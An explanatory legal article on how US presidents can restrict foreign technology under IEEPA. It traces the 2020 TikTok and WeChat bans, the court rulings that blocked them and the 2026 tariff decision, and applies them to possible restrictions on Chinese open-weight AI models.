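# US executive bans on foreign technology: the TikTok precedent and foreign AI models

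## How an executive order can restrict foreign technology

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the executive branch of the federal government. Since 2019, presidents have used these orders, and agency rules based on them, to restrict foreign software and equipment on national security grounds. In the best-known attempt, President Donald Trump tried in 2020 to ban TikTok, a short-video app owned by ByteDance, whose core operations are in China. Federal courts blocked that ban, but Congress passed its own law against TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. By the summer of 2026, officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) models, many of which anyone can download and run.

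### Where the power comes from

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order, and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue one. Nobody seriously disputes that a president may direct subordinates, and many orders do only that, for example by setting up advisory committees or asking agencies to review how they serve the public. To bind a private company, an order needs the force of law. It has that force only if the president's authority comes from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, or from a power that Congress has delegated.

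The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, hours before a planned national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills, without relying on a particular statute. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself" (FindLaw).

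To decide whether a president may act, judges still use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case, which Open Casebook reprints in part. Presidential authority is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Authority is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. A president who wants to keep out a foreign product therefore first looks for a statute that grants the power, and has to read its exceptions closely too.

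For technology, that statute has mostly been the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign-linked transactions after declaring a national emergency. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. IEEPA also exempts some subjects, and the courts that blocked the 2020 TikTok ban relied on those exemptions. Because Trump had invoked a specific statute, the judges considered how far it reached and did not need Jackson's categories.

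A president can also revoke a predecessor's executive orders without Congress's approval. President Joe Biden withdrew the 2020 TikTok order in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on it.

### From the president to the company

Under IEEPA, the president declares a national emergency, issues an order describing the threat, and usually delegates the detailed work to a department, often Commerce or the Treasury. The department then decides which dealings with the affected companies to forbid. These are called "prohibited transactions". Under IEEPA, violators face civil fines and, if the violation is willful, up to twenty years in prison.

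The Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023) describes how this process worked for TikTok. Trump declared an emergency in 2019 over the ability of foreign adversaries (governments that US rules treat as hostile) to exploit weak points in American communications technology. In August 2020 he issued the TikTok order, which left it to the Secretary of Commerce to identify the prohibited transactions. The Secretary's list included carrying TikTok in a mobile app store and providing it with internet hosting. The prohibitions applied to the businesses that connected users to TikTok, not to the users.

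Delegation also affects whom a plaintiff can sue and under what law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets out how federal agencies must act, and for many rules it requires them to publish a proposal and take comments before the rule binds anyone. It also allows courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary, breaks a statute or the Constitution, or skips a required procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that nobody can challenge the president's own acts under the APA. But a company can challenge what an agency does to carry out the president's order, as Richards notes, and a court can set that action aside if it conflicts with the governing statute. Companies therefore usually sue the officials who enforce an order (the steel companies sued the Secretary of Commerce, not Truman). They can add constitutional claims, such as a violation of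 free speech.

The procedure for drafting the order gives challengers much weaker grounds for a lawsuit. Under a 1962 order by President John F. Kennedy, since amended by his successors, a draft goes to the president's budget office and then to the Attorney General, who checks its form and legality. Presidents have skipped these steps, and doing so carries no legal penalty. Challengers instead argue that the order, as agencies apply it, exceeds the authority granted by a statute or violates the Constitution.

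A ban can destroy a business within weeks, and a full trial takes much longer, so plaintiffs in these suits ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that halts the government's action while the case goes on. To get one, they must show, among other things, that they will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair later. The TikTok plaintiffs won at this stage, and the parties dropped the cases after Biden withdrew the order. In the 2020 rulings, trial judges therefore decided only who was likely to win. Other courts may give their reasoning some weight but are not bound by it.

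### What a ban may forbid

People use the word "ban" for measures that bind quite different people, and the legal difficulty changes with each.

The easiest restriction to impose is a ban on the government's own use. Agencies choose their own tools, and Atlantic Council fellow JP Schnapper-Casteras, who opposes a general ban on Chinese models, accepts that Washington has ample room to decline to buy them. The government's authority is less clear when a rule extends to private firms that receive government money. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, urged the Commerce Secretary to bar contractors as well as agencies from using Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. A report from two House committees in November recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and out of sensitive functions in critical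 infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Private companies run much of that infrastructure, so the recommendation would affect much more than the government's own use. Contract conditions also have legal limits. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) a federal appeals court struck down President Bill Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labor law.

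A ban on supply applies to the companies that deliver a product, such as app stores, hosting firms and sellers. The 2020 TikTok order took this approach, and Congress used it again in the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 (PAFACA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2025), the act stops certain services from helping to distribute, maintain or update an app controlled by a foreign adversary unless its owners sell it. This approach is practical because a handful of large American companies control the app stores and have a great deal to lose, so the government needs to watch only them. A similar order for AI has already come up inside the White House. It would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, according to a source in Axios's *The secret Trump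 administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who feared it would harm innovation blocked the proposal.

A ban on private use would make it unlawful for a person to have or run the software. Neither the 2020 list nor PAFACA went that far. The Commerce Department stressed in 2020 that it was restricting "business-to-business transactions" and not what users sent one another, partly to avoid IEEPA's exceptions. The courts were not persuaded and described the effect as a ban on TikTok in the United States. A supply ban can therefore be treated as close to a ban on use when the product cannot work without its suppliers.

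Companies that use foreign software inside their own business don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Airbnb, the rental platform, runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the infrastructure of US-based providers, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House report by the news site Bot Mutiny. Airbnb is both a user of Qwen and a supplier, because guests who write to its support assistant are talking to a version of the model. An order against "supply" would need to specify whether it covered Airbnb, the infrastructure provider or both, which would determine how many American businesses it affected.

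No general federal ban on private use of Chinese models existed as of July 28, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), and the House committees were still only recommending narrower limits in late November. A government can also discourage use without forbidding it. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the real process was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and pointed to purchasing rules, threats of trade restrictions and public pressure on American firms. Measures such as public warnings are hard to challenge in court because they require no power over private conduct.

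### How a foreign AI model reaches Americans

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose low-cost models drew wide attention in January 2025, is a useful example because Americans can get its models in several ways.

One way a foreign AI model reaches users is through the developer's own app. DeepSeek released a free chatbot alongside its models in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence*. Users' questions go to the company's servers. This arrangement is close to TikTok's, and the same orders to app stores would apply. An individual could still reach the service through a virtual private network, which disguises the user's location, although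 Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that missing apps and blocked payments remain effective obstacles.

Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. The model is hosted, meaning that it runs on someone else's servers, and the customer pays for each use. Every request carries the user's question, and often background documents and the earlier conversation. A request to DeepSeek's V3 model can contain 100,000 words, according to Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*. A startup that builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's API sends pieces of its own code to China with each request, and its customers may not know. The US government could order American companies to stop buying such access,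 but Fedasiuk objects that they could route requests through intermediaries.

But the servers need not be in China. If the developer has published the weights, an American cloud company can run the model on its own machines and sell access through an API. Customers then use a Chinese model without sending anything to a Chinese company. Airbnb's arrangement is roughly like this, and Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, the delivery company, had paid a Chinese developer. For the purposes of a ban, the category "hosted" is therefore too broad to be very useful unless we know who the host is.

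Users can also download the weights and run the model themselves. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone can run them outside the developer's app or API and keep control of their own data. Once a company has downloaded the model, the developer plays no part in running it. The company can run it on a network with no outside connection, where regulators would struggle to find out which model it was using.

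Nobody has a full count of such use either. Meinhardt and colleagues rely on partial indicators, mainly from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of newly published derivatives (models adapted from existing ones) were based on Chinese models. Downloads are a poor measure of real use, since one company may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for millions of customers. The count of derivatives is more relevant to enforcement, because each is a separate file, often under a new name and from a developer who is not Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) contrasted these models with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which workers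 can at least find and remove from cell towers.

A model can quickly go from a hosted service to a downloadable file. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, launched its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. An order against Moonshot's own service would have covered almost all American use of K3 on July 26, but by July 28 it would have missed anyone who had downloaded the weights.

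### TikTok as a precedent

TikTok is a natural comparison because courts have tested both an emergency order and an act of Congress against it, and because the complaints about DeepSeek are so similar. Critics argue that ByteDance and DeepSeek are both open to pressure from Beijing under Chinese law, and that both collect data from Americans and could shape what Americans see. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, thought the government's interest was even greater for DeepSeek, since people ask a chatbot about everything, including confidential matters. The comparison holds up well for DeepSeek's app. It is much weaker for downloaded weights, which can run without sending data to China or relying on the app stores and hosts that both TikTok measures targeted. Courts may also treat a file of numbers, or the text a model generates, differently from the videos that TikTok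 users make for one another. Fedasiuk expects the risks from Chinese models to exceed TikTok's but opposes an outright ban. He argues that copies sit on dozens of sites, and that a rule broad enough to matter could sweep up thousands of derivatives from developers with no connection to Chinese security services.

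## From emergency declaration to TikTok ban: the 2020 orders

The law behind the 2020 TikTok ban grew out of wartime sanctions. For much of the twentieth century, presidents relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which came to cover declared emergencies as well as wars. In 1977 Congress confined that act to declared wars and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. The powers stayed essentially the same, as government lawyers in the TikTok case wrote in their *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020). But a president now has to follow a set procedure before using them.

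### What IEEPA lets a president do

The procedure starts with a threat that must come wholly or largely from abroad and endanger the country's national security, foreign policy or economy. These criteria give a president wide discretion. In 2025, for example, Trump cited "large and persistent" trade deficits as such a threat.

The president then declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to the government's brief, Congress left "national emergency" undefined because senators thought it wrong to specify in advance the emergencies a president might face. It relied on oversight instead. The president must send the declaration to Congress at once and report on it afterwards, and Congress must meet every six months to consider ending the emergency. Trump sent the TikTok order to Congress under the reporting rules, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2020)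 published it as a House document.

Congressional oversight has rarely been a strong check, because ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago. Trump did not need to declare a new emergency to act against TikTok, because he had renewed the 2019 one in May 2020.

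Once an emergency exists, most of the president's power comes from a single clause of the statute, 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(1)(B). The clause lists nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate", "nullify" and "prohibit", and a wide range of activities, including acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting property, and any transaction involving it. A president can apply any of the verbs to any of the activities. The government has used the clause to block diamond imports from insurgents in Sierra Leone and, in 2020, to act against companies that hosted TikTok.

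A foreign country or foreign national must have "any interest" in the property. An app that a Chinese company owns and operates easily meets this condition. It is less clear what interest a Chinese developer keeps in a copy of model weights that it has published for anyone to use. If the developer has none, a president could not use this clause against the copy. Even where a foreign interest exists, IEEPA's exceptions for personal communications and informational materials apply.

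A separate statute lets the president delegate these powers to the head of an agency. Anyone who violates a prohibition risks a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Treasury rules reproduced by CustomsMobile. On a hosting contract worth $10 million, the limit would be $20 million. For a willful violation, a court can also impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, a prison sentence.

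OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, raised the figure from $368,136 to $377,700 in January 2025. The amount normally rises with inflation every year, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented the release of the price data needed for the calculation (law firm Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, 2026).

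### The order of August 6, 2020

In *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok* (2020), Trump gave data collection and influence as his grounds for acting. TikTok automatically collected users' locations and their browsing and search histories, which he wrote could let the Chinese Communist Party track federal employees and contractors, build files for blackmail and spy on companies. He also wrote that TikTok reportedly censored material about protests in Hong Kong and China's treatment of Uyghurs, and that the party might use the app for disinformation, such as videos with debunked theories about the origins of Covid-19.

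Most of the order's claims concerned what might happen. To show that the risks were real, Trump noted that the Department of Homeland Security and the armed forces had already banned TikTok from government phones and that India had banned it nationwide. The influence argument later caused the government trouble in court because IEEPA's exceptions protect the movement of information across borders.

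Trump's order prohibited, starting 45 days after he signed it, any transaction with ByteDance or its subsidiaries that Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross identified. Ross was to identify those transactions at the end of the same 45 days, so for about six weeks companies that did business with ByteDance knew a ban was coming but not which of their dealings it would cover. Existing contracts were not exempt. Trump also prohibited attempts to evade the ban and authorized Ross to use all of the president's IEEPA powers to carry out the order.

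### Commerce's memorandum

Ross based his decision on a 25-page internal memorandum dated September 17, 2020. Judge Carl Nichols summarized the memorandum at length in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), the suit that TikTok and ByteDance brought against the ban.

On data, Commerce's staff argued that China was building huge databases of Americans' personal information to help it choose targets for espionage. ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing, and China's National Intelligence Law allows the intelligence services to take control of a company's facilities and communications equipment. The staff also described close ties between the company and the state. ByteDance had closed one of its platforms after pressure from the Communist Party, signed a cooperation agreement with a Chinese security agency, and placed more than 130 party committee members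 in management positions. TikTok kept a backup of its American data in Singapore with Alibaba, which was subject to the same Chinese laws. The staff counted users' videos and voices as data too, since China could use them to train facial and voice recognition systems.

Much of the evidence about propaganda came from Douyin, ByteDance's version of TikTok for China, where more than 500 government agencies, party organizations and official media outlets had accounts. The memorandum also cited press reports that ByteDance had censored or restricted TikTok content worldwide on subjects the party considered controversial.

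This is good evidence that Beijing could pressure ByteDance, but much weaker evidence that it had done so to get Americans' data. Nichols mentions no such case in his summary. IEEPA did not require the department to show one, because the statute lets the president respond to a threat before any harm occurs. The two sides also disagreed about how many people were affected. The memorandum counted about 30 million monthly users in the United States, while TikTok's complaint put the number of American users at over 100 million.

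Commerce's staff concluded that TikTok posed an "immitigable risk" unless ByteDance sold it completely. Talks about a sale were already under way because Trump had signed a separate order on August 14 requiring ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations. The staff therefore recommended imposing the prohibitions in two stages, to reduce some of the risk immediately and leave time for the talks.

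### The five prohibitions

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Identification of Prohibited Transactions To Implement Executive Order 13942* (2020) turned the recommendation into five specific prohibitions. The department drew up an almost identical list for WeChat, a messaging and payment app owned by the Chinese company Tencent. All dates below are in 2020.

| Prohibited activity | Who would have had to stop | TikTok | WeChat |
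|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing or updating the app through an app store | App store operators | September 27 | September 20 |
| Hosting the service | Cloud and server companies | November 12 | September 20 |
| Content delivery, which keeps copies of material on servers near users | Delivery networks | November 12 | September 20 |
| Internet transit and peering arranged directly for the app, which carry its traffic between networks | Network operators | November 12 | September 20 |
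| Using the app's code, functions or services in other software available in the US | Software developers | November 12 | September 20 |
| Moving money through the app | Payment providers | Not on the list | September 20 |

The department had originally set September 20 as the start date for the app store prohibition on TikTok, then delayed it by a week. It also reserved the right to prohibit other transactions with ByteDance later.

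The first stage, from September 27, would have stopped new users from downloading TikTok from American app stores and existing users from getting automatic updates. Existing users could otherwise have carried on as before, as the government's lawyers stressed in court. The second stage, in November, would have made the service itself hard to run by cutting it off from the companies that stored its videos and carried them to phones.

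Taken literally, the prohibition on reusing TikTok's code covered any developer whose software relied on a TikTok function, which might have included a news site that embedded TikTok videos. Of the 2020 prohibitions, it most resembles a ban on derivatives of a Chinese AI model, because it applied to the code even in products made by other companies.

To keep ordinary users out of the ban, the department exempted the exchange of "personal or business information" between them. It also exempted employees' wages, work on apps meant for use outside the United States, the storage of TikTok users' data in the United States, and anything needed to complete a sale of the company. Users could therefore have kept posting videos without breaking any rule, although the service might have stopped working by mid-November.

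Commerce Department staff wrote that the measures did not directly prohibit anyone from downloading or using TikTok, but conceded that they "may ultimately make the application less effective" and could be "challenging" for American users. The department was more direct in public, describing the prohibitions in its September 18 press release as protecting users "by eliminating access to these applications and significantly reducing their functionality" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2020). That statement is difficult to reconcile with the argument that the department was regulating only deals between companies.

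### The WeChat order

Trump signed the WeChat order on the same day as the TikTok order and based it on the same 2019 emergency. *Executive Order Addressing the Threat Posed by WeChat* (2020) also cites data collection, censorship and disinformation. Trump further argued that WeChat could help the Chinese Communist Party monitor Chinese visitors who were experiencing a free society, perhaps for the first time. He cited a Chinese database that a researcher reportedly discovered in 2019, which held billions of WeChat messages, some from the United States.

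The WeChat order was narrower than the TikTok order. Trump had allowed Ross to prohibit any transaction with ByteDance, but only those transactions with Tencent that were "related to WeChat", so the order didn't cover Tencent's other businesses.

The timetable, however, was harsher. All six prohibitions in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Identification of Prohibited Transactions to Implement Executive Order 13943* (2020) were due to start on September 20, with no second stage for negotiations. The exemption for users was also less useful than it looked, because it allowed people to send each other money over WeChat while the list prohibited companies from providing the payment service needed to transfer it.

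No prohibition on either list took effect. A federal court in California blocked the WeChat measures on September 19, in a lawsuit by users, and the department withdrew the list before its formal publication. Other courts blocked all the TikTok measures before they were due to start. After Biden revoked both orders, the department confirmed in its *Rescission of Identification of Prohibited Transactions With Respect to TikTok and WeChat* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2021) that the lists were rescinded.

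### What judges will review

Courts rarely question whether a declared emergency is real. Congress did not define the term, so judges have no legal standard for reviewing a declaration, and they are reluctant to replace the executive's predictions about national security with their own. Challengers also have little to gain from raising the question, because a company can keep operating if a court strikes down the prohibition, without anyone having to persuade a judge that the president was wrong about China.

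The government tried to extend this restraint to the prohibitions themselves, arguing in the TikTok case that Congress had kept oversight of a president's IEEPA actions for itself, so courts could not review Commerce's decision under the APA. Nichols rejected the argument. The provisions the government cited deal with how presidents declare, report and end emergencies, and TikTok was challenging Ross's list and how he had arrived at it, not the emergency. The federal appeals court in Washington had already, in 2003, applied APA review to an agency decision made under an IEEPA order, when the Holy Land Foundation contested its designation as a terrorist entity.

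A judge can therefore accept the president's account of the threat and still ask whether the statute permits the response. The Supreme Court did much the same in the tariff case. The government argued that courts could not review an emergency declaration, and the majority struck down the tariffs without deciding whether either declared emergency was genuine.

### The 2026 tariff decision and the power to prohibit

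In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA for tariffs. He declared one emergency over drug trafficking and another over trade deficits, then imposed duties on imports from almost every country. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The government's case depended on two words in the clause, "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart. Roberts wrote for the majority that "regulate" does not normally include taxing, and that the government could not name a statute in which it did. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. The majority also found that none of the clause's other eight verbs allows the president to raise revenue.

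That last argument helps a president who wants to ban something. The majority described the nine verbs as different ways to sanction foreign actors or control Americans who trade with them, and gave "prohibiting transactions" as one of its examples. Trump and Ross did not need to stretch "regulate" when they prohibited transactions in 2020, because "prohibit" is in the text. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion offers similar support. She concluded from the committee reports that Congress had meant to delegate a power to "freeze and control foreign property transactions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

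The government had argued that a president who may prohibit imports must be able to do something milder, such as tax them. The majority disagreed, holding that tariffs differ from IEEPA's other powers "in kind, not degree". The result is a little strange, since IEEPA may allow a president to ban a foreign product but not to charge a small duty on it. A software ban therefore has a stronger legal basis under IEEPA than a software tax would.

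A challenger to a future ban might hope to use another part of Roberts's opinion, on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they read a statute as granting a power of extraordinary economic or political importance. Roberts would have applied the doctrine to the tariffs, with no exception for emergencies. But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part, so it is not binding. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute gave the same answer. The three dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, thought IEEPA authorized tariffs clearly enough to satisfy the doctrine.

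Even the three justices who relied on the doctrine might not extend it to a software ban. Roberts put great weight on Congress's control over taxation, and on the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years, whereas presidents have used it many times to prohibit transactions. A challenger would have to argue that the ban was new, for example because it applied to Americans running a file on their own computers rather than to businesses dealing with a foreign company.

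The decision leaves more doubt about measures short of a ban. The majority held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs, but declined to define its limits further. A special charge on American companies that host Chinese models would probably fail if its purpose was to raise revenue. The hosting rule that officials blocked inside the White House would raise no revenue. If a president based such a rule on IEEPA, the government could defend it as regulation. Because the statute allows a president to act through licenses, the government could also defend the rule as a prohibition with a license for companies that met its security and liability conditions.

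## Why courts blocked the TikTok ban: the exceptions for information and personal communication

IEEPA lets a president prohibit transactions, but the same section exempts personal communication and information, among other subjects. These two exceptions cover most of what people do on TikTok, and in autumn 2020 two federal judges relied on them to block the ban. The judges used different tests, so a future order might pass one and fail the other.

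### The two exceptions

Both exceptions appear in *Presidential authorities*, the same section of the U.S. Code that grants the president's powers. The section denies the president any authority to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" anything these exceptions cover. The personal-communication exception, paragraph (b)(1), protects letters, telegrams, phone calls and "other personal communication" that do not involve "a transfer of anything of value". The informational-materials exception, paragraph (b)(3), protects the import and export of "any information or informational materials", whether commercial or not. Congress gave examples of these materials, including publications, films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds, but did not limit the exception to them.

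The personal-communication exception was in the original act. Congress added the information exception in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, after the government had seized shipments of magazines and books from countries under embargo. Lawmakers also objected to the Treasury's rules on Cuba, which in theory let Americans import Cuban posters and books but required them to pay into a blocked American bank account in the seller's name. Few sellers would ship goods on those terms.

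Most of the examples in the 1988 text were physical objects, such as posters, phonograph records and microfilm. The Treasury still restricted payments to Cuba for television rights, and the broadcaster ABC challenged the restriction in *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. In 1994 Congress widened the exception through the Free Trade in Ideas Act, which added the word "information", listed CD-ROMs, artworks and news wires, and extended the protection to any "format or medium of transmission". In their report on the bill, members of Congress wrote that they had chosen the words "directly or indirectly" to give the exception a "broad scope", and that no embargo should restrict information that the First Amendment protects.

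The exception does not protect exports that would break the espionage laws or exports restricted by two provisions of export-control law (for one of them, only where the controls serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy). This carve-out begins "The exports exempted" and does not mention imports, so a president cannot use it to keep information out of the country. The 1988 wording was less clear, since it excluded materials "otherwise controlled for export", apparently whether they were entering or leaving the country. Congress repealed both export-control provisions in 2018 but left the references to them in place, so it is uncertain how much of the carve-out still works even for exports.

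### Marland v. Trump: what the ban would do

Three people who earned money from TikTok videos sued on September 18, 2020, the same day TikTok and ByteDance did. Douglas Marland had 2.7 million followers. Cosette Rinab earned between $5,000 and $10,000 for each video she made for fashion brands and other companies, and Alec Chambers had received $12,000 for promoting a chewing gum.

On September 26, 2020, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania refused to block the app store prohibition, in part because the three plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm. Judge Carl Nichols blocked that prohibition the next day in TikTok's own case, hours before it was due to start. The three plaintiffs returned to court to fight the November prohibitions, which would have cut off hosting and other services. On October 30, Beetlestone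 blocked all the prohibitions in *Marland v. Trump*.

Beetlestone reasoned that TikTok videos are informational materials because they resemble the films, artworks and photographs that Congress named. Without hosting, TikTok would stop working for more than 100 million Americans, who would lose the ability to exchange videos with one another and with over 600 million users abroad. The prohibitions therefore regulated informational materials at least "indirectly", even though they applied only to dealings between businesses. The government argued in October that the November measures might only slow the app down, but Beetlestone pointed out that its lawyers had told her in September that the measures would "actually prevent users from using the app".

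The government's main reply was that the exception applies only when informational materials are the "intended object" of a measure. It said the ban was aimed at TikTok's commercial dealings and that any burden on users' videos was incidental. Beetlestone rejected this argument because of the amendment's history. Before 1988, courts had upheld trade sanctions that hampered the exchange of books and films because the harm was incidental to a commercial purpose, and Congress added the word "indirectly" to the statute to end that practice. She concluded that she had to judge the ban by its effect, whatever the government's object. She accepted that some measures affect information too slightly for the exception to apply, but saw no need to draw the line in a case about shutting down an entire platform.

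Although only three people had sued, Beetlestone blocked the prohibitions nationwide. Hosting companies serve the app as a whole, and at the hearing neither side could explain how those companies might keep it running for three creators and their millions of followers while cutting off everyone else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions but still let judges order whatever is needed to protect the plaintiffs fully. Beetlestone's reasoning seems to fit that rule.

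### TikTok v. Trump: what the government was trying to do

Nichols wrote two opinions for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In the first, on September 27, he dealt only with the app store prohibition and relied on both its "purpose and effect". He accepted TikTok's comparison of itself to a news wire, a service that sends news to the press and the public. Like a wire, TikTok mainly carries material made by other people.

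His second opinion, on December 7, covered the other four prohibitions and rested on a narrower test. Nichols reasoned that "regulate" and "prohibit" are verbs that need an object, and that "directly" and "indirectly" describe how a regulator reaches that object, so even indirect regulation must have a target. He concluded that the exceptions apply only when the government is aiming at information or personal communication, whether directly or indirectly. They do not forbid a measure aimed at something else that incidentally burdens information. On this point Nichols sided with the government, rejecting TikTok's argument that purpose was irrelevant.

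The government still lost, because of what its own officials had written. Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally look at the documents the agency had when it decided, and give little weight to explanations that lawyers supply later. Trump and the Commerce Department had both given two goals, keeping Americans' data from China and keeping out Chinese propaganda, and the department's memorandum counted "text, images, video, and audio" as data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia therefore found that much of what the government wanted to control was, by its own description, informational material.

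The government's lawyers relied on a passage near the end of the memorandum that mentioned only data collection. At the November hearing, they went further and claimed that the prohibitions did not indirectly regulate anything, not even data. Nichols replied that the memorandum still had another goal, even though that passage mentioned only one.

He illustrated the test with the *New York Times*. If the government closed the newspaper for smuggling drugs along with its papers, it might not be regulating news, even though the news would stop. Closing it to keep out Russian propaganda would violate the statute, even if officials acted only against its banks, ink suppliers or hosting companies.

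### Cuban posters and the meaning of "indirectly"

Both judges had to address an older case that the government cited in its defense. Daniel Walsh imported political posters and wanted to visit Cuba in 1988 to choose some and meet the artists. The Treasury allowed him to pay for posters, packing, insurance and shipping but refused him a license to spend money on the trip. Walsh complained that he could buy $1 million worth of posters but could not spend $300 traveling to see them. He argued that the Berman Amendment, which Congress had also added to the older Trading with the Enemy Act, barred any measure that "significantly burdens" trade in informational materials.

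In *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Treasury's refusal to allow payments for travel to Cuba to buy posters. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that Walsh's reading of the exception would give Cuba too much power over the embargo. Under that reading, if Cuba required poster buyers to fly on its state airline and buy unrelated Cuban goods, the United States would have to allow those payments. Williams found it reasonable for the Treasury to consider travel "too tangential" to the actual import of posters.

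The D.C. Circuit's decision on Cuban posters did not bind Beetlestone, and in any case she did not consider closing a platform used by 100 million Americans a tangential effect. It did bind Nichols, who read it as depending on the government's stated goals of depriving Cuba of hard currency and making a political statement against its government. Neither goal concerned posters, whereas the goals of the TikTok ban concerned what appeared on TikTok.

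The weakness of this reading is that the blocked accounts Congress wanted to abolish in 1988 were also currency controls. If only the ultimate goal counts, the Treasury could have defended them as an effort to keep dollars from Cuba, and the amendment would have missed one of its main targets. Nichols answered that the blocked-account rules named informational materials and so had them as an object. That explains the example, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how officials word a rule. Beetlestone's test fits the history better, though it leaves judges to decide case by case how large an effect must be to count.

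The choice of test could decide a future case. If the Commerce Department banned a video app solely because its code stole passwords, the ban would probably survive Nichols's test, because its object would be to stop theft. But under Beetlestone's test, a judge would still have to decide whether cutting off millions of people's videos could count as a tangential effect. Nichols noted that the government might have lawful options if it pursued "different regulatory objects".

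Williams accepted the Treasury's reading of the statute without deciding that it was the best one. He followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) but left in place earlier decisions that had relied on it. The ruling on travel therefore stands, but an agency that now proposes a narrow reading of the exceptions cannot expect the same deference.

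### Custom-made software and the Treasury rule

The government also relied on a Treasury rule, written for the embargo on Iran, that excludes from the exception any material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". Under the rule, Americans may not pay in advance for a work that does not exist yet, apart from subscriptions to widely circulated magazines. They also may not provide services that help create or market informational materials.

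A federal appeals court had upheld this rule in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). Ali Amirnazmi was a chemical engineer who, according to Judge Anthony Scirica's opinion, aimed to make Iran "a global chemical powerhouse". His product, ChemPlan, was software for planning chemical production. *Court upholds Iranian trade sanctions* (2011), a blog post on the decision, describes it as a "dynamic" tool that projected demand from variables the user chose. Amirnazmi argued that the informational-materials exception protected ChemPlan, but the court disagreed and upheld his convictions.

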